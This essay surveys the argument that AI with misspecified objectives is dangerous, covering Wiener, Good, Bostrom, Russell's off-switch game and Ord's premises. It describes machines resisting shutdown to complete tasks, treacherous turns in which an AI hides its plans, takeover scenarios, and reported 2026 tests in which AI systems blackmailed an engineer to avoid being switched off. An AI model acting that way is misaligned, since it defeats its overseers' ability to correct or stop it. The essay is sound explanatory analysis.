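# The Case for AI Risk from Wrong Objectives in Three Popular Books of 2019–2020

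## The argument for AI risk before 2019, and the three books

Between October 2019 and October 2020, three books presented an argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers: *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, and *The Alignment Problem* by the writer Brian Christian. The argument runs roughly as follows. People build machines to achieve objectives, but the objectives they write down leave out much of what they care about. A machine that pursues such an objective can do harm, and a more capable machine can do more. A machine more capable than its makers might do harm that nobody can undo.

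The idea that AI could be dangerous because it has the wrong objectives was about sixty years old when the three books appeared. Two mathematicians had written down most of it by 1965. By 2014 it had grown into a long philosophical argument that relied heavily on a second idea, that machines might improve themselves very quickly.

### Objectives and what they leave out

Much of modern AI rests on machine learning. Instead of writing out rules for a task, programmers write a general procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program does well on examples. Somebody has to define "does well". For a spam filter, it might mean making as few mistakes as possible on emails that people have already sorted by hand. This is the filter's objective, meaning what its makers build or train it to achieve. They often write the objective as a number to make as large or as small as possible.

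Reinforcement learning extends this to action. The system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever has earned more reward in the past. The reward function sets how much reward each action or state earns. If the designers care about something that the reward function leaves out, nothing in training pushes the system to protect it.

Suppose a grower installs a program to run her greenhouse and gives it one point for every kilogram of tomatoes. The program tries one watering schedule that yields 100 kilograms a week on 2,000 litres of water, and another that yields 104 kilograms on 20,000 litres but empties a well the neighbours also use. Training settles on the second because it scores higher. The program is working correctly, but the grower left the well out of the reward function even though she cared about it. If she takes off one point for every hundred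 litres, the first schedule scores 80 and the second minus 96. But the reward function still ignores fertiliser in the stream and the heat her pickers work in, and a program that searches widely enough may find a schedule that makes those worse to grow a few more tomatoes.

This is objective misspecification, which means giving a machine an objective that omits or distorts something its makers care about. In a greenhouse it is a nuisance, because the grower sees the dry well and switches the program off. Anyone who argues that misspecification could cause a catastrophe has to explain why, in some cases, nobody would be able to switch the machine off.

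### Wiener's purpose and Good's explosion

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave one explanation of the risk as early as 1960. He had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

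Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that learned. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to things like pieces gained and command of the board, and plays the move with the highest total. The learning version periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have matched the games it won, and continues with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. He thought that such a machine was no longer under its maker's complete control, meaning only that the programmer no longer understood many of the steps by which it reached its moves.

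Wiener thought speed made this worse, because people steer by feedback, which may come too late. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine built to run a push-button war could not be trained on real experience, since enough of that experience would probably destroy humanity first, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but leads to the nation's destruction. Wiener therefore warned that where people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later writers, including Russell, draw on this warning.

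Wiener's warning applies even to a machine that is not cleverer than its owner in general, as long as it acts quickly and irrevocably, in ways the owner cannot follow. He also worried about cleverer machines, and compared them to the educated Greek slave who ends up running his Roman master's affairs, because he thought complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Decades later, a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk took place, posted *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* to point out how strongly some passages in Wiener's paper overlap with the forum's own themes.

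The idea of runaway self-improvement came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought the result could be utopia or human extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

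The version that people remember came six years later, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It makes the argument in one paragraph, which the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints in full. Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

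The proviso is easy to read past, and Good does not seem to have lost much sleep over it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. (He also guessed that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which has held up better than most technical forecasts of 1965.)

A machine that can design a better machine will not necessarily set off an "explosion". Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then never exceeds 20 units, however many redesigns follow. If each redesign instead adds at least as much as the last, ability grows without limit. Good did not say which case he expected or why. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and the founder of LessWrong, took up the question much later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He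 started from Good's paragraph, reframed the question as how much growth "cognitive reinvestment" (using ability to gain more ability) yields, and treated it as an open problem.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, combined these pieces in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014). The title refers to an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every field. Brundage (2015), in a review for *Futures*, wrote that the book's three parts roughly follow its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It sold well for a dense work of philosophy, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly recommended it.

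The part on dangers rests on three theses, according to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). One is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that nobody could stop it. Good's intelligence explosion matters most for this thesis, because rival projects have time to catch up if ability climbs slowly, but a climb of days or weeks may leave one system far ahead of the rest. The other two theses concern what such a system would do with its lead, and Bostrom had already defended them in an earlier paper.

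Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the first of them the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A system could be highly intelligent in this sense and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach or making paperclips. Bostrom argued that the thesis survives the obvious objection that a truly intelligent being would see that paperclips are a silly thing to live for. He reasoned that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan very well and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

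This thesis is only about what is possible, so it is not alarming by itself. As Bostrom said, it also allows for a superintelligence that cares about human welfare. The alarming part is a further claim, that a simple goal such as calculating digits of pi is probably easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values. The 2012 paper does little to support that claim. In a footnote, Bostrom referred readers to preliminary notes by Yudkowsky and by Daniel Dewey on what he called the value-loading problem, the problem of getting human values into a machine. Yudkowsky had worked on this for years and had coined the term "friendly AI" for superintelligent systems that reliably carry out human values.

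The instrumental convergence thesis says that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate ones. These are instrumental goals, things worth pursuing because they help with almost anything else. Bostrom, who credited earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro, discussed five:

- staying in existence, since an agent that is still around can go on working towards its goal;
- keeping its present final goals, since an agent with new goals will stop serving the old ones;
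- becoming more intelligent;
- acquiring better technology;
- acquiring resources.

None of this requires a fear of death or a lust for power. A modest goal doesn't obviously help either. Suppose somebody tells a machine to make exactly 32 paperclips. Bostrom noted that once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be worth a little less than the last, but still worth something if the machine had nothing better to do and lost nothing by checking.

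He hedged the thesis more than popular retellings suggest. An agent may change its own goals to win the trust of others. An agent among rivals of similar power may have nothing left to acquire, or acquiring more may take too much. Knowing that a system has reason to seek resources is also not enough to predict how it will seek them. He still held that a machine may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves its goal, and that its conduct would change at once if destroying humanity served the goal better.

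### Badly stated goals in the 2014 argument

*Superintelligence* already warned about sensible goals that are badly expressed, as well as outlandish ones such as making paperclips. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, contains a story about an AI whose final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first the AI can do this only in the intended way, by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and earning money. Its work improves as it becomes more capable, until it is clever enough to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Nobody can stop it if it already has a decisive advantage, and if it doesn't, it may hide the plan until it does.

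The examples of the grower's tomatoes and the sponsor's happiness go wrong in the same way. Someone writes down a stand-in for what they want, which works while the system has few options but fails when it has many. The same chapter of *Superintelligence* calls this perverse instantiation and treats it as one of several "malignant" failures, which end in human extinction and leave no chance to try again. Such failures require a good deal of success in building AI, since only a very competent machine could cause one.

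Bostrom also used the story to make a point about evidence. He imagined years in which driverless vehicles crash now and then, engineers make them smarter, and the crashes become rarer. Everyone concludes, from good data, that smarter AI is safer AI. The conclusion holds for weak systems but fails for a system strong enough to gain from dropping its good behaviour. Bostrom called this reversal the treacherous turn. If the argument is right, a long record of good conduct is poor evidence that a much stronger system will be safe, and it is hard to say what observation of the weaker systems would count against the argument.

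In Bostrom's 2014 argument, a badly stated goal is fatal because the machine has a lead over everyone else, which it gains mainly through rapid self-improvement. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives his central thesis as the claim that a superintelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Both the objective and the explosion were already part of the argument, but the books of 2019 and 2020 put the objective first and relied much less on the explosion.

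### Three books in twelve months

Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard AI textbook. In 2016 he and colleagues founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley to work on the control of advanced systems. Viking published his *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* in the United States on 8 October 2019. Russell wrote it for readers without technical training, and in it he asks his own field to stop building machines around fixed objectives.

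Ord is an Australian philosopher who in 2020 was a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was director, so his book is more directly connected to *Superintelligence* than the other two are. Bloomsbury published *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* in Britain on 5 March 2020, and Hachette published the American edition on 24 March, as the coronavirus pandemic was closing much of the world. The book surveys risks that might permanently destroy humanity's potential, from asteroids and nuclear war to engineered pandemics, for readers who may be new to the subject. AI takes up only part of one chapter, although Ord ranks it as the largest single risk.

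Christian is an American writer with a computer science degree from Brown University. He had earlier written *The Most Human Human* (2011), on what computers reveal about human nature, and co-written *Algorithms to Live By* (2016). W. W. Norton published *The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* on 6 October 2020. Christian told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that the book draws on four years of research and about a hundred interviews with machine-learning researchers. It is the closest of the three books to reportage, and it suits readers who want to learn about the daily work of people in the field as well as their fears.

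When the three books were being written, the leading AI systems were game-playing agents. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, had reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. In 2019, the American company OpenAI released GPT-2, which could continue a written prompt for a few passable paragraphs.

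## Human Compatible: Russell's case against machines with fixed objectives

*Human Compatible* traces the danger to a definition of intelligence that many AI researchers learned from Russell's own textbook. As Russell explains in lecture slides from 2020, people are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and the field applied the same definition to machines. But a machine starts out with no objectives, so somebody has to put them in, and an intelligent machine is reliably beneficial only if its makers have managed to give it what they actually want. Russell thinks people should instead want beneficial machines, whose actions we can expect to achieve *our* objectives.

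### The standard model

Russell calls the usual practice, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it, the standard model of AI. "We build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go", he writes (quoted in a review of the book by the interfaith group AI and Faith). The greenhouse program with its point per kilogram of tomatoes fits this description, and so does a chess program whose objective is to win. In conference slides, Russell (2017) pointed out that economics, statistics, operations research and control theory also take the objective as given from outside.

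Some readers doubted that anyone holds this view. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *Human Compatible*, reports seeing no expert consensus promoting the standard model and few people defending it against Russell. A commenter replied that nobody had needed to promote it because it is how people do AI research. Nearly every algorithm in the field, from old-fashioned search to reinforcement learning, assumes that the goal has already been specified. The commenter's one exception was human–robot interaction, where researchers had already found that objectives are hard to write down. The commenter's view seems the better reading of Russell, who is criticising the way researchers usually work more than a position they defend.

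In Russell's view, giving machines fixed objectives did little damage while the machines were weak and could affect only a few things. If engineers got the objective wrong, they could usually switch the machine off, fix the objective and try again. So the standard model works if the objective is complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. Russell thinks neither condition will hold as AI becomes more powerful.

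### King Midas and the gorillas

Russell illustrates his argument about objectives with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. His food, drink and family turned to gold too, and he died of hunger and misery. The wish was clear and the god granted it exactly, but it left out exceptions that Midas would have thought too obvious to mention. Russell told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, that a robot at Midas's side would have corrected the wish, since he only wanted to turn a few objects he chose to gold. Such a robot would treat the king's words as evidence about what he wants, and much of Russell's remedy follows from this idea.

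*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a more everyday example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The obvious repair is to reward a clean floor instead, but then the robot has a reason to keep the children out of the room. Each repair covers only the omission that somebody noticed, and people care about so many things that they often notice one only when something threatens it. Russell later wrote, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that this difficulty will make the standard model "progressively untenable" in the real world.

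Russell uses the story of Midas to explain how a wish goes wrong, and gorillas to explain why nobody could take it back. Gorillas and humans descend from common ancestors that lived millions of years ago. Whether gorillas survive now depends on what humans decide about forests, farmland and hunting, although very few humans wish them harm. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep control of their own future in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

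Russell made a related point in a September 2026 interview, NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He said that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans could make them extinct because they cannot comprehend nuclear weapons. People may be just as unable to picture how they would lose control to a superintelligent machine. The analogy is a fair reply to anyone who wants a full account in advance of how that would happen. But it also makes the danger harder to check, so by itself it gives the argument only limited support.

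The gorilla comparison is also incomplete, because people will choose their machines' objectives, whereas gorillas never had a say in what humans want. If people could choose well, a machine's greater intelligence would work in their favour. Russell therefore needs the story of Midas to explain why they would choose badly.

### The robot that has to fetch the coffee

The natural reply is that people can always switch the machine off. Alan Turing considered this in a 1951 radio talk, imagining people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote the talk in *The Off-Switch Game* and ask how well his idea would work. They also mention a more recent version, that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself.

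Russell answers with a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. His slides give its reasoning in three lines. The robot must fetch the coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Therefore it must disable its off switch. (The next line on the slide brings in a Taser.)

Staying switched on is therefore an instrumental goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom had argued before Russell. His version is striking mainly because the task is so ordinary. If a machine is built to make as many paperclips as possible, a reader may feel that the mistake was giving it an unlimited goal, but Russell's machine only has to fetch one cup of coffee.

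Russell's argument implies that a robot sent to fetch coffee has an incentive to resist being switched off. The robot will act on that incentive only if it knows the switch exists, foresees that somebody might press it, can do something about it, and expects interfering to help more than hurt. Today's hotel delivery robots are a long way from this. Even a clever robot should simply get the coffee if nobody is likely to stop it, or if tampering with the switch would alarm everyone in the café.

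### Why more competence makes a wrong objective worse

One of the 2020 slides reads, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" Part of the reason is how programs search for plans. An objective includes some quantities and leaves others free. A weak program tries a few plans, most of them close to what people already do, so the free quantities change little. A stronger program tries many more, including some that push a free quantity to an extreme to gain slightly more of what the objective includes. The greenhouse program found such a plan when it used ten times the water to grow four more kilograms of tomatoes. Russell believes that the systems that select social media content have already done something similar to their users.

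A machine that is better at finding ways to achieve its objective is also better at finding ways around a person who wants to correct it. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says we can expect a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to take pre-emptive steps, including acquiring physical and computing resources and defending itself against interference. The Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* page quotes his comparison with a chess match between humanity and a machine that has the wrong objective, which he thinks humanity would lose.

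A more competent machine therefore does more harm and leaves people less chance to repair it. The argument depends on how capable the machine is compared with the people trying to correct it, not on whether it became that capable through an intelligence explosion.

Russell argues that greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem as long as the objective stays fixed, even though a more intelligent machine would presumably be better at working out what its makers meant. The greenhouse program could learn that the grower cares about the neighbours' well, and even that she would be furious about it, and still score its plans by yield in kilograms. Knowledge of what people want changes the program's behaviour only if the objective makes that knowledge count. Russell proposes building machines in which it does.

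### Three principles for beneficial machines

The remedy starts with three principles. The review from AI and Faith gives them in the book's own words:

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." So the machine has no interest of its own, such as survival, to weigh against them.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Nobody has to write down everything that matters before switching it on.
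3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." What people do, including what they say and what they stop the machine from doing, is evidence that the machine learns from.

The reviewer at AI and Faith compares Russell's three principles to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but the resemblance is mostly in the number. Asimov's laws are orders built into his fictional robots, whereas Russell's principles are meant to guide researchers on what kind of machine to aim for. In Russell's earlier slides, the machine maximizes "human values", which the book changes to "preferences". The newer word makes it clearer that he means whatever people would rather have happen, and that the machine does not have to settle which moral theory is true.

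Russell thinks machines need to be uncertain about their objectives. A machine that is sure of its objective never asks whether a plan is acceptable, because the plan is already the best one by that objective. It will ignore people even if they shout that it's about to destroy the world. A machine that is unsure has a reason to ask before acting and to take such warnings seriously. Russell complains that AI researchers had ignored this possibility, and he calls the omission "a huge blind spot".

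*Book review* notes that Russell's principles also remove a machine's incentive to tamper with its reward signal. A reinforcement learner that can access this signal may do better by tampering with it than by doing its job. But if the real reward is the satisfaction of human preferences, which the machine cannot observe directly, the signal is only evidence of that reward, and tampering with it gains the machine nothing.

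Russell doesn't intend the third principle as an instruction to copy people, though it can easily sound like one. A machine that watches a burglar should learn something about what burglars want without imitating the burglary.

Some of Russell's worries would remain even if machines behaved well. According to Gilbey's (2019) review of *Human Compatible* for *Times Higher Education*, the last chapter warns that humanity could lose its autonomy to a global AI it can no longer manage. Russell cites E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) and thinks the solution is likely to be cultural rather than technical.

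### Assistance games

Russell and his Berkeley colleagues had expressed much of this mathematically three years before the book appeared. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) defines a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions, assigns a probability to each, and revises the probabilities as it watches the human act. The book calls this kind of set-up an assistance game.

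The paper's title refers to inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that Russell had helped to develop. Reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers from observed behaviour the reward function that would explain it. A robot that simply adopted the reward function it inferred would end up wanting coffee itself after watching somebody get coffee every morning. In an assistance game, the robot's aim is always that the person gets what she wants.

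Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person acts as she would if the robot weren't there, which is a poor way to teach. Somebody who wants a robot to make coffee will explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are. She may let it try, even if the first coffee is bad. In the assistance game, nobody has to program the players to teach or ask questions, because they share a reward and each does better when the robot learns.

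The paper's office-supplies example illustrates this with numbers. A woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only she knows it. She moves first and makes two items. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only about her own move, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

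Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot learned more from demonstrations that an algorithm had designed to be instructive than from demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible. It learned best when it expected the human to be fairly, but not perfectly, rational. Because algorithms simulated both the human and the robot, the experiment supports the mathematics but provides little evidence about how actual people would behave.

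The paper acknowledges a larger gap, which is that its main theorem simplifies the two-player problem by assuming that both players can follow a plan agreed in advance. It calls this "clearly infeasible in reality". It also compares the robot with an employee, for whom good incentives are hard to write because employees have desires of their own. The paper argues, reasonably for robots in 2016, that a robot has none, so misalignment arises entirely because the human knows something about the reward that the robot doesn't.

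### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* applies this set-up to the coffee robot's last step. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person (by disabling the switch, for example), switch itself off, or defer. If it defers, it announces its plan and waits while the person either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the proposed action is worth to her.

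Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +50 to the person with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is, but makes the wrong decision with probability *e*.

| The robot's choice | If the action is worth +50 (probability 0.6) | If the action is worth −50 (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +50 | −50 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
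| Defer to a person who always judges rightly | +50 | 0 | 30 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability *e* | 50(1 − *e*) | −50*e* | 30 − 50*e* |

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 on average. If the robot defers to a perfect judge, it still collects the 50 whenever the action is good, but she switches it off whenever the action is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 50 = 30. The extra 20 comes from preventing a loss of 50 in 40% of cases. The robot leaves the switch alone because being switched off means it has avoided a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

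Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +50. It then gets 50 whether it acts at once or defers to a perfect judge. If the judge errs even once in a hundred times, deferring yields only 49.5, so the robot does better to disable the switch. The coffee robot is in the same position, because a machine with a fixed objective is in effect certain. Such a machine accepts an off switch only if it believes that the person who controls the switch never makes a mistake.

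The arithmetic also helps to explain the blind spot. In many problems, a machine that is unsure of the reward can use the average instead and behave exactly the same. Here, a machine that did so would treat the action as worth a sure 10 and have no reason to wait. The shortcut is valid only when the machine can't learn more about the reward, and here it can learn more from whether a person who knows what she wants switches it off.

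If the person errs with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 0.6 × 50(1 − *e*), or 30 − 30*e*. She allows a bad action with probability *e*, which subtracts 0.4 × 50*e*, or 20*e*. Deferring is therefore worth 30 − 50*e*, which exceeds the 10 from acting only when *e* is below 0.4. At *e* = 0.5, when her judgment is no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth 5.

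The figure 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it goes ahead, and this follows from the equal stakes. Let *p*, at least one half, be the probability that the action is good, and suppose the action is worth 50 if good and −50 if bad. Acting is worth 100*p* − 50, and deferring to a person who errs with probability *e* is worth 50*p* − 50*e*, so deferring is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The robot therefore defers to anyone less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 90% sure defers only to people who err less than one time in ten, and this test becomes harder to pass as the robot learns more about what people want.

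The reliability required of the person falls again if the robot thinks that a mistake might be very harmful. Suppose it is 99% sure that an action is worth +50, but sees a 1% chance that it is worth −2,000. Acting is still worth 29.5 on average. Deferring to a person who errs with probability *e* is worth 49.5 − 69.5*e*, which is better if *e* is less than about 29%. So a machine that has learned a great deal will keep deferring only if it still takes seriously the possibility that it has missed something terrible.

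Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. In their formula, the person lets an action of value *U* go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less rational person. With β at 25, she makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time on an action worth 50 and about 45% of the time on one worth 5. They also assumed that the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring is then σ²*s* − |μ|*c*, where *s* measures how strongly the person's decisions respond to the action's value and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is less sure and when her choices track what is good for her, and less reason when it already has a strong view and she often disagrees.

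Machines should not always defer to people. *Human Compatible* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't tell whether something is wrong with the driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

The paper shows that a robot less sure than its evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of possible actions. Designers should therefore make a machine only as uncertain as the evidence supports. The paper also acknowledges that its game involves a single decision, and that the person's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn more in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

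Russell's book gives a simpler example, in which a robot decides whether to book an expensive hotel room for its owner. The value of the booking to her could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, while asking her first is worth 18. A 2017 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, drops the bell curve and the particular formula for human error as unrealistic. It finds that five statistics determine what the robot will do, whatever it believes and however the person errs. This result is more general, but the robot still needs an accurate model of how people err.

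### What Russell says in 2026

Seven years later, Russell still defends this diagnosis and applies it to his own textbook. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with ERR Novaator, the Estonian public broadcaster's science site, he discussed the first edition, from 1994, which presented AI as the design of agents that maximize a performance measure. This suited the work of the time, where success meant finding the shortest route, winning a game or picking up a cup. Russell said he had failed to notice the standard model in the book, or that the model breaks down in the real world, where no single measure can include everything that matters. He added that the same edition already contained an example of the problem, an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner.

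A month earlier, the technology news site The Information had interviewed him for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, and Russell said "I think it's about time". According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. He thinks people take it to mean that we must build machines that know exactly what we want and help us get it, which he considers unattainable. He also thinks it is wrong to assume that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

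This fits the book, though the headline makes it sound like a change of heart. Russell assumes in his principle of uncertainty that machines will not know our preferences perfectly, and in the off-switch game a machine that believes it knows them has no reason to defer to us. He regrets the word "alignment", which others adopted with enthusiasm. Christian used it in the title of his book, and Russell's own group used it in 2016, when they formally defined "the value alignment problem".

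His account of where bad objectives come from has changed more. In February 2026, Mint (2026) reported his remarks in New Delhi that training language models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe" and that no amount of papering over will fix it. He explained why more fully in November, in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. Until about 2020, he said, researchers tried to build machines that choose actions likely to serve given interests, but then they "started just imitating human beings". The people who wrote the training text want to stay alive, get rich, win votes and gain power, so a machine that imitates them, he argued, is likely to acquire the same objectives. He pointed to tests in which AI systems, believing that an engineer was about to switch them off, blackmailed him with what they found in his email.

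Russell now also talks of a survival instinct that machines pick up from us, which is a different argument from the one about coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* says explicitly that self-preservation does not come from a built-in instinct, and that any objective is enough to produce it. The blackmail tests cannot show which explanation is right, since a model might threaten the engineer because it has worked out that it can't finish its task if it's off, or because cornered characters do so in the stories it learned from. Russell's list of human wants is also selective, since the same text contains plenty of loyalty, shame and kindness, and a machine that imitates people might pick those up as well.

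If Russell is right about imitation, his own remedy becomes harder to apply. An assistance game needs a robot whose only reward is the human's. A model that has picked up ambitions from its training text is more like the employee in the 2016 comparison, who has other desires. If the model is pursuing something other than our preferences, uncertainty about them gives it no reason to defer. In ERR Novaator he still recommended machines that are never completely sure of their objective, partly to stop chatbots from flattering their users. But he also asked for an off switch that doesn't depend on the machine's cooperation, a cryptographic stop code that a model could not crack, alter or delete when it copies itself.

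## The Precipice: Ord's case that flawed rewards could cost humanity control

Ord makes his case about AI in thirteen pages (137 to 149), which a LessWrong contributor copied out in *The best way so far to explain AI risk* as a short introduction for newcomers. Russell begins with a definition of intelligence, whereas Ord begins with why humans, rather than some other species, run the planet. He asks whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, his term for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also outcomes in which people survive under arrangements they can never change.

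### The argument step by step

Ord writes in continuous prose. Set out as numbered premises, his argument runs like this:

1. Humans control their own future because no other species matches their mental abilities.
2. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpassed people in almost every domain would end that advantage. Without a very good plan for keeping control, people should expect to lose it.
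3. One of the leading routes to AGI combines deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, with reinforcement learning.
4. Human values are too complex for anyone to write down as a reward function, and researchers are not yet close to inferring them from behaviour.
5. So any attempt in the near term to give an AI human values would produce a flawed copy, and the more capable the AI, the further its results would drift from what people want.
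6. A sufficiently intelligent agent that maximizes such a reward would have reason to resist shutdown and correction, gather resources, take control from people, and hide its intentions until resistance was useless.
7. If its intelligence greatly exceeded ours, we should not expect to win the conflict.

Humanity would then have permanently given up control of its future. Ord allows that the result might still be decent if we were lucky in how a few people had set up the system that took over.

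Ord doesn't say how likely each step is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and gives a rough probability for each of the six premises in a similar argument. Ord splits his own estimate, 1 chance in 10 over the next century, only once. He starts from roughly even odds that AI able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive in that time, which leaves about 1 chance in 5 for all the other steps together. A reader who finds that too high has to guess which of those steps they and Ord disagree about.

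### What Ord argues for and what he asserts

Ord supports the claim that intelligence gave humans control mostly by referring back to his opening chapter and comparing people with chimpanzees and blackbirds. This resembles Russell's comparison with gorillas and has a similar weakness. One clever human alone in a forest poses little threat to gorillas. Humans dominate partly because they are numerous, cooperate, and inherit what earlier generations learned.

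Ord supports the premise about reinforcement learning with results from games. AlphaZero went from novice to grandmaster at chess in four hours, and the same algorithm far surpassed every human at Go within eight hours. In 2015 researchers designed an algorithm that learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels and score alone, which Ord calls a proof of concept for general agents. These results show impressive generality, but every game comes with a score. Ord claims only that reinforcement learning is one of the leading routes to AGI, and he later found that the field had taken another.

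The premise about human values matters most to the case against wrong objectives, but Ord gives it the least support. He dismisses hand-written reward functions in one sentence, saying that our values are "too complex and subtle to specify by hand". Russell's vacuum cleaner example is more convincing. To illustrate how a machine could infer values, Ord describes a drone that watches an expert pilot and learns that it should reach its destination without flying too close to obstacles. Most of what matters to a drone pilot is visible in the flying, but much of what matters to a person is never so easy to observe. Even a perfect reading of one person's values would leave out everyone else, whose values differ, change and are often uncertain.

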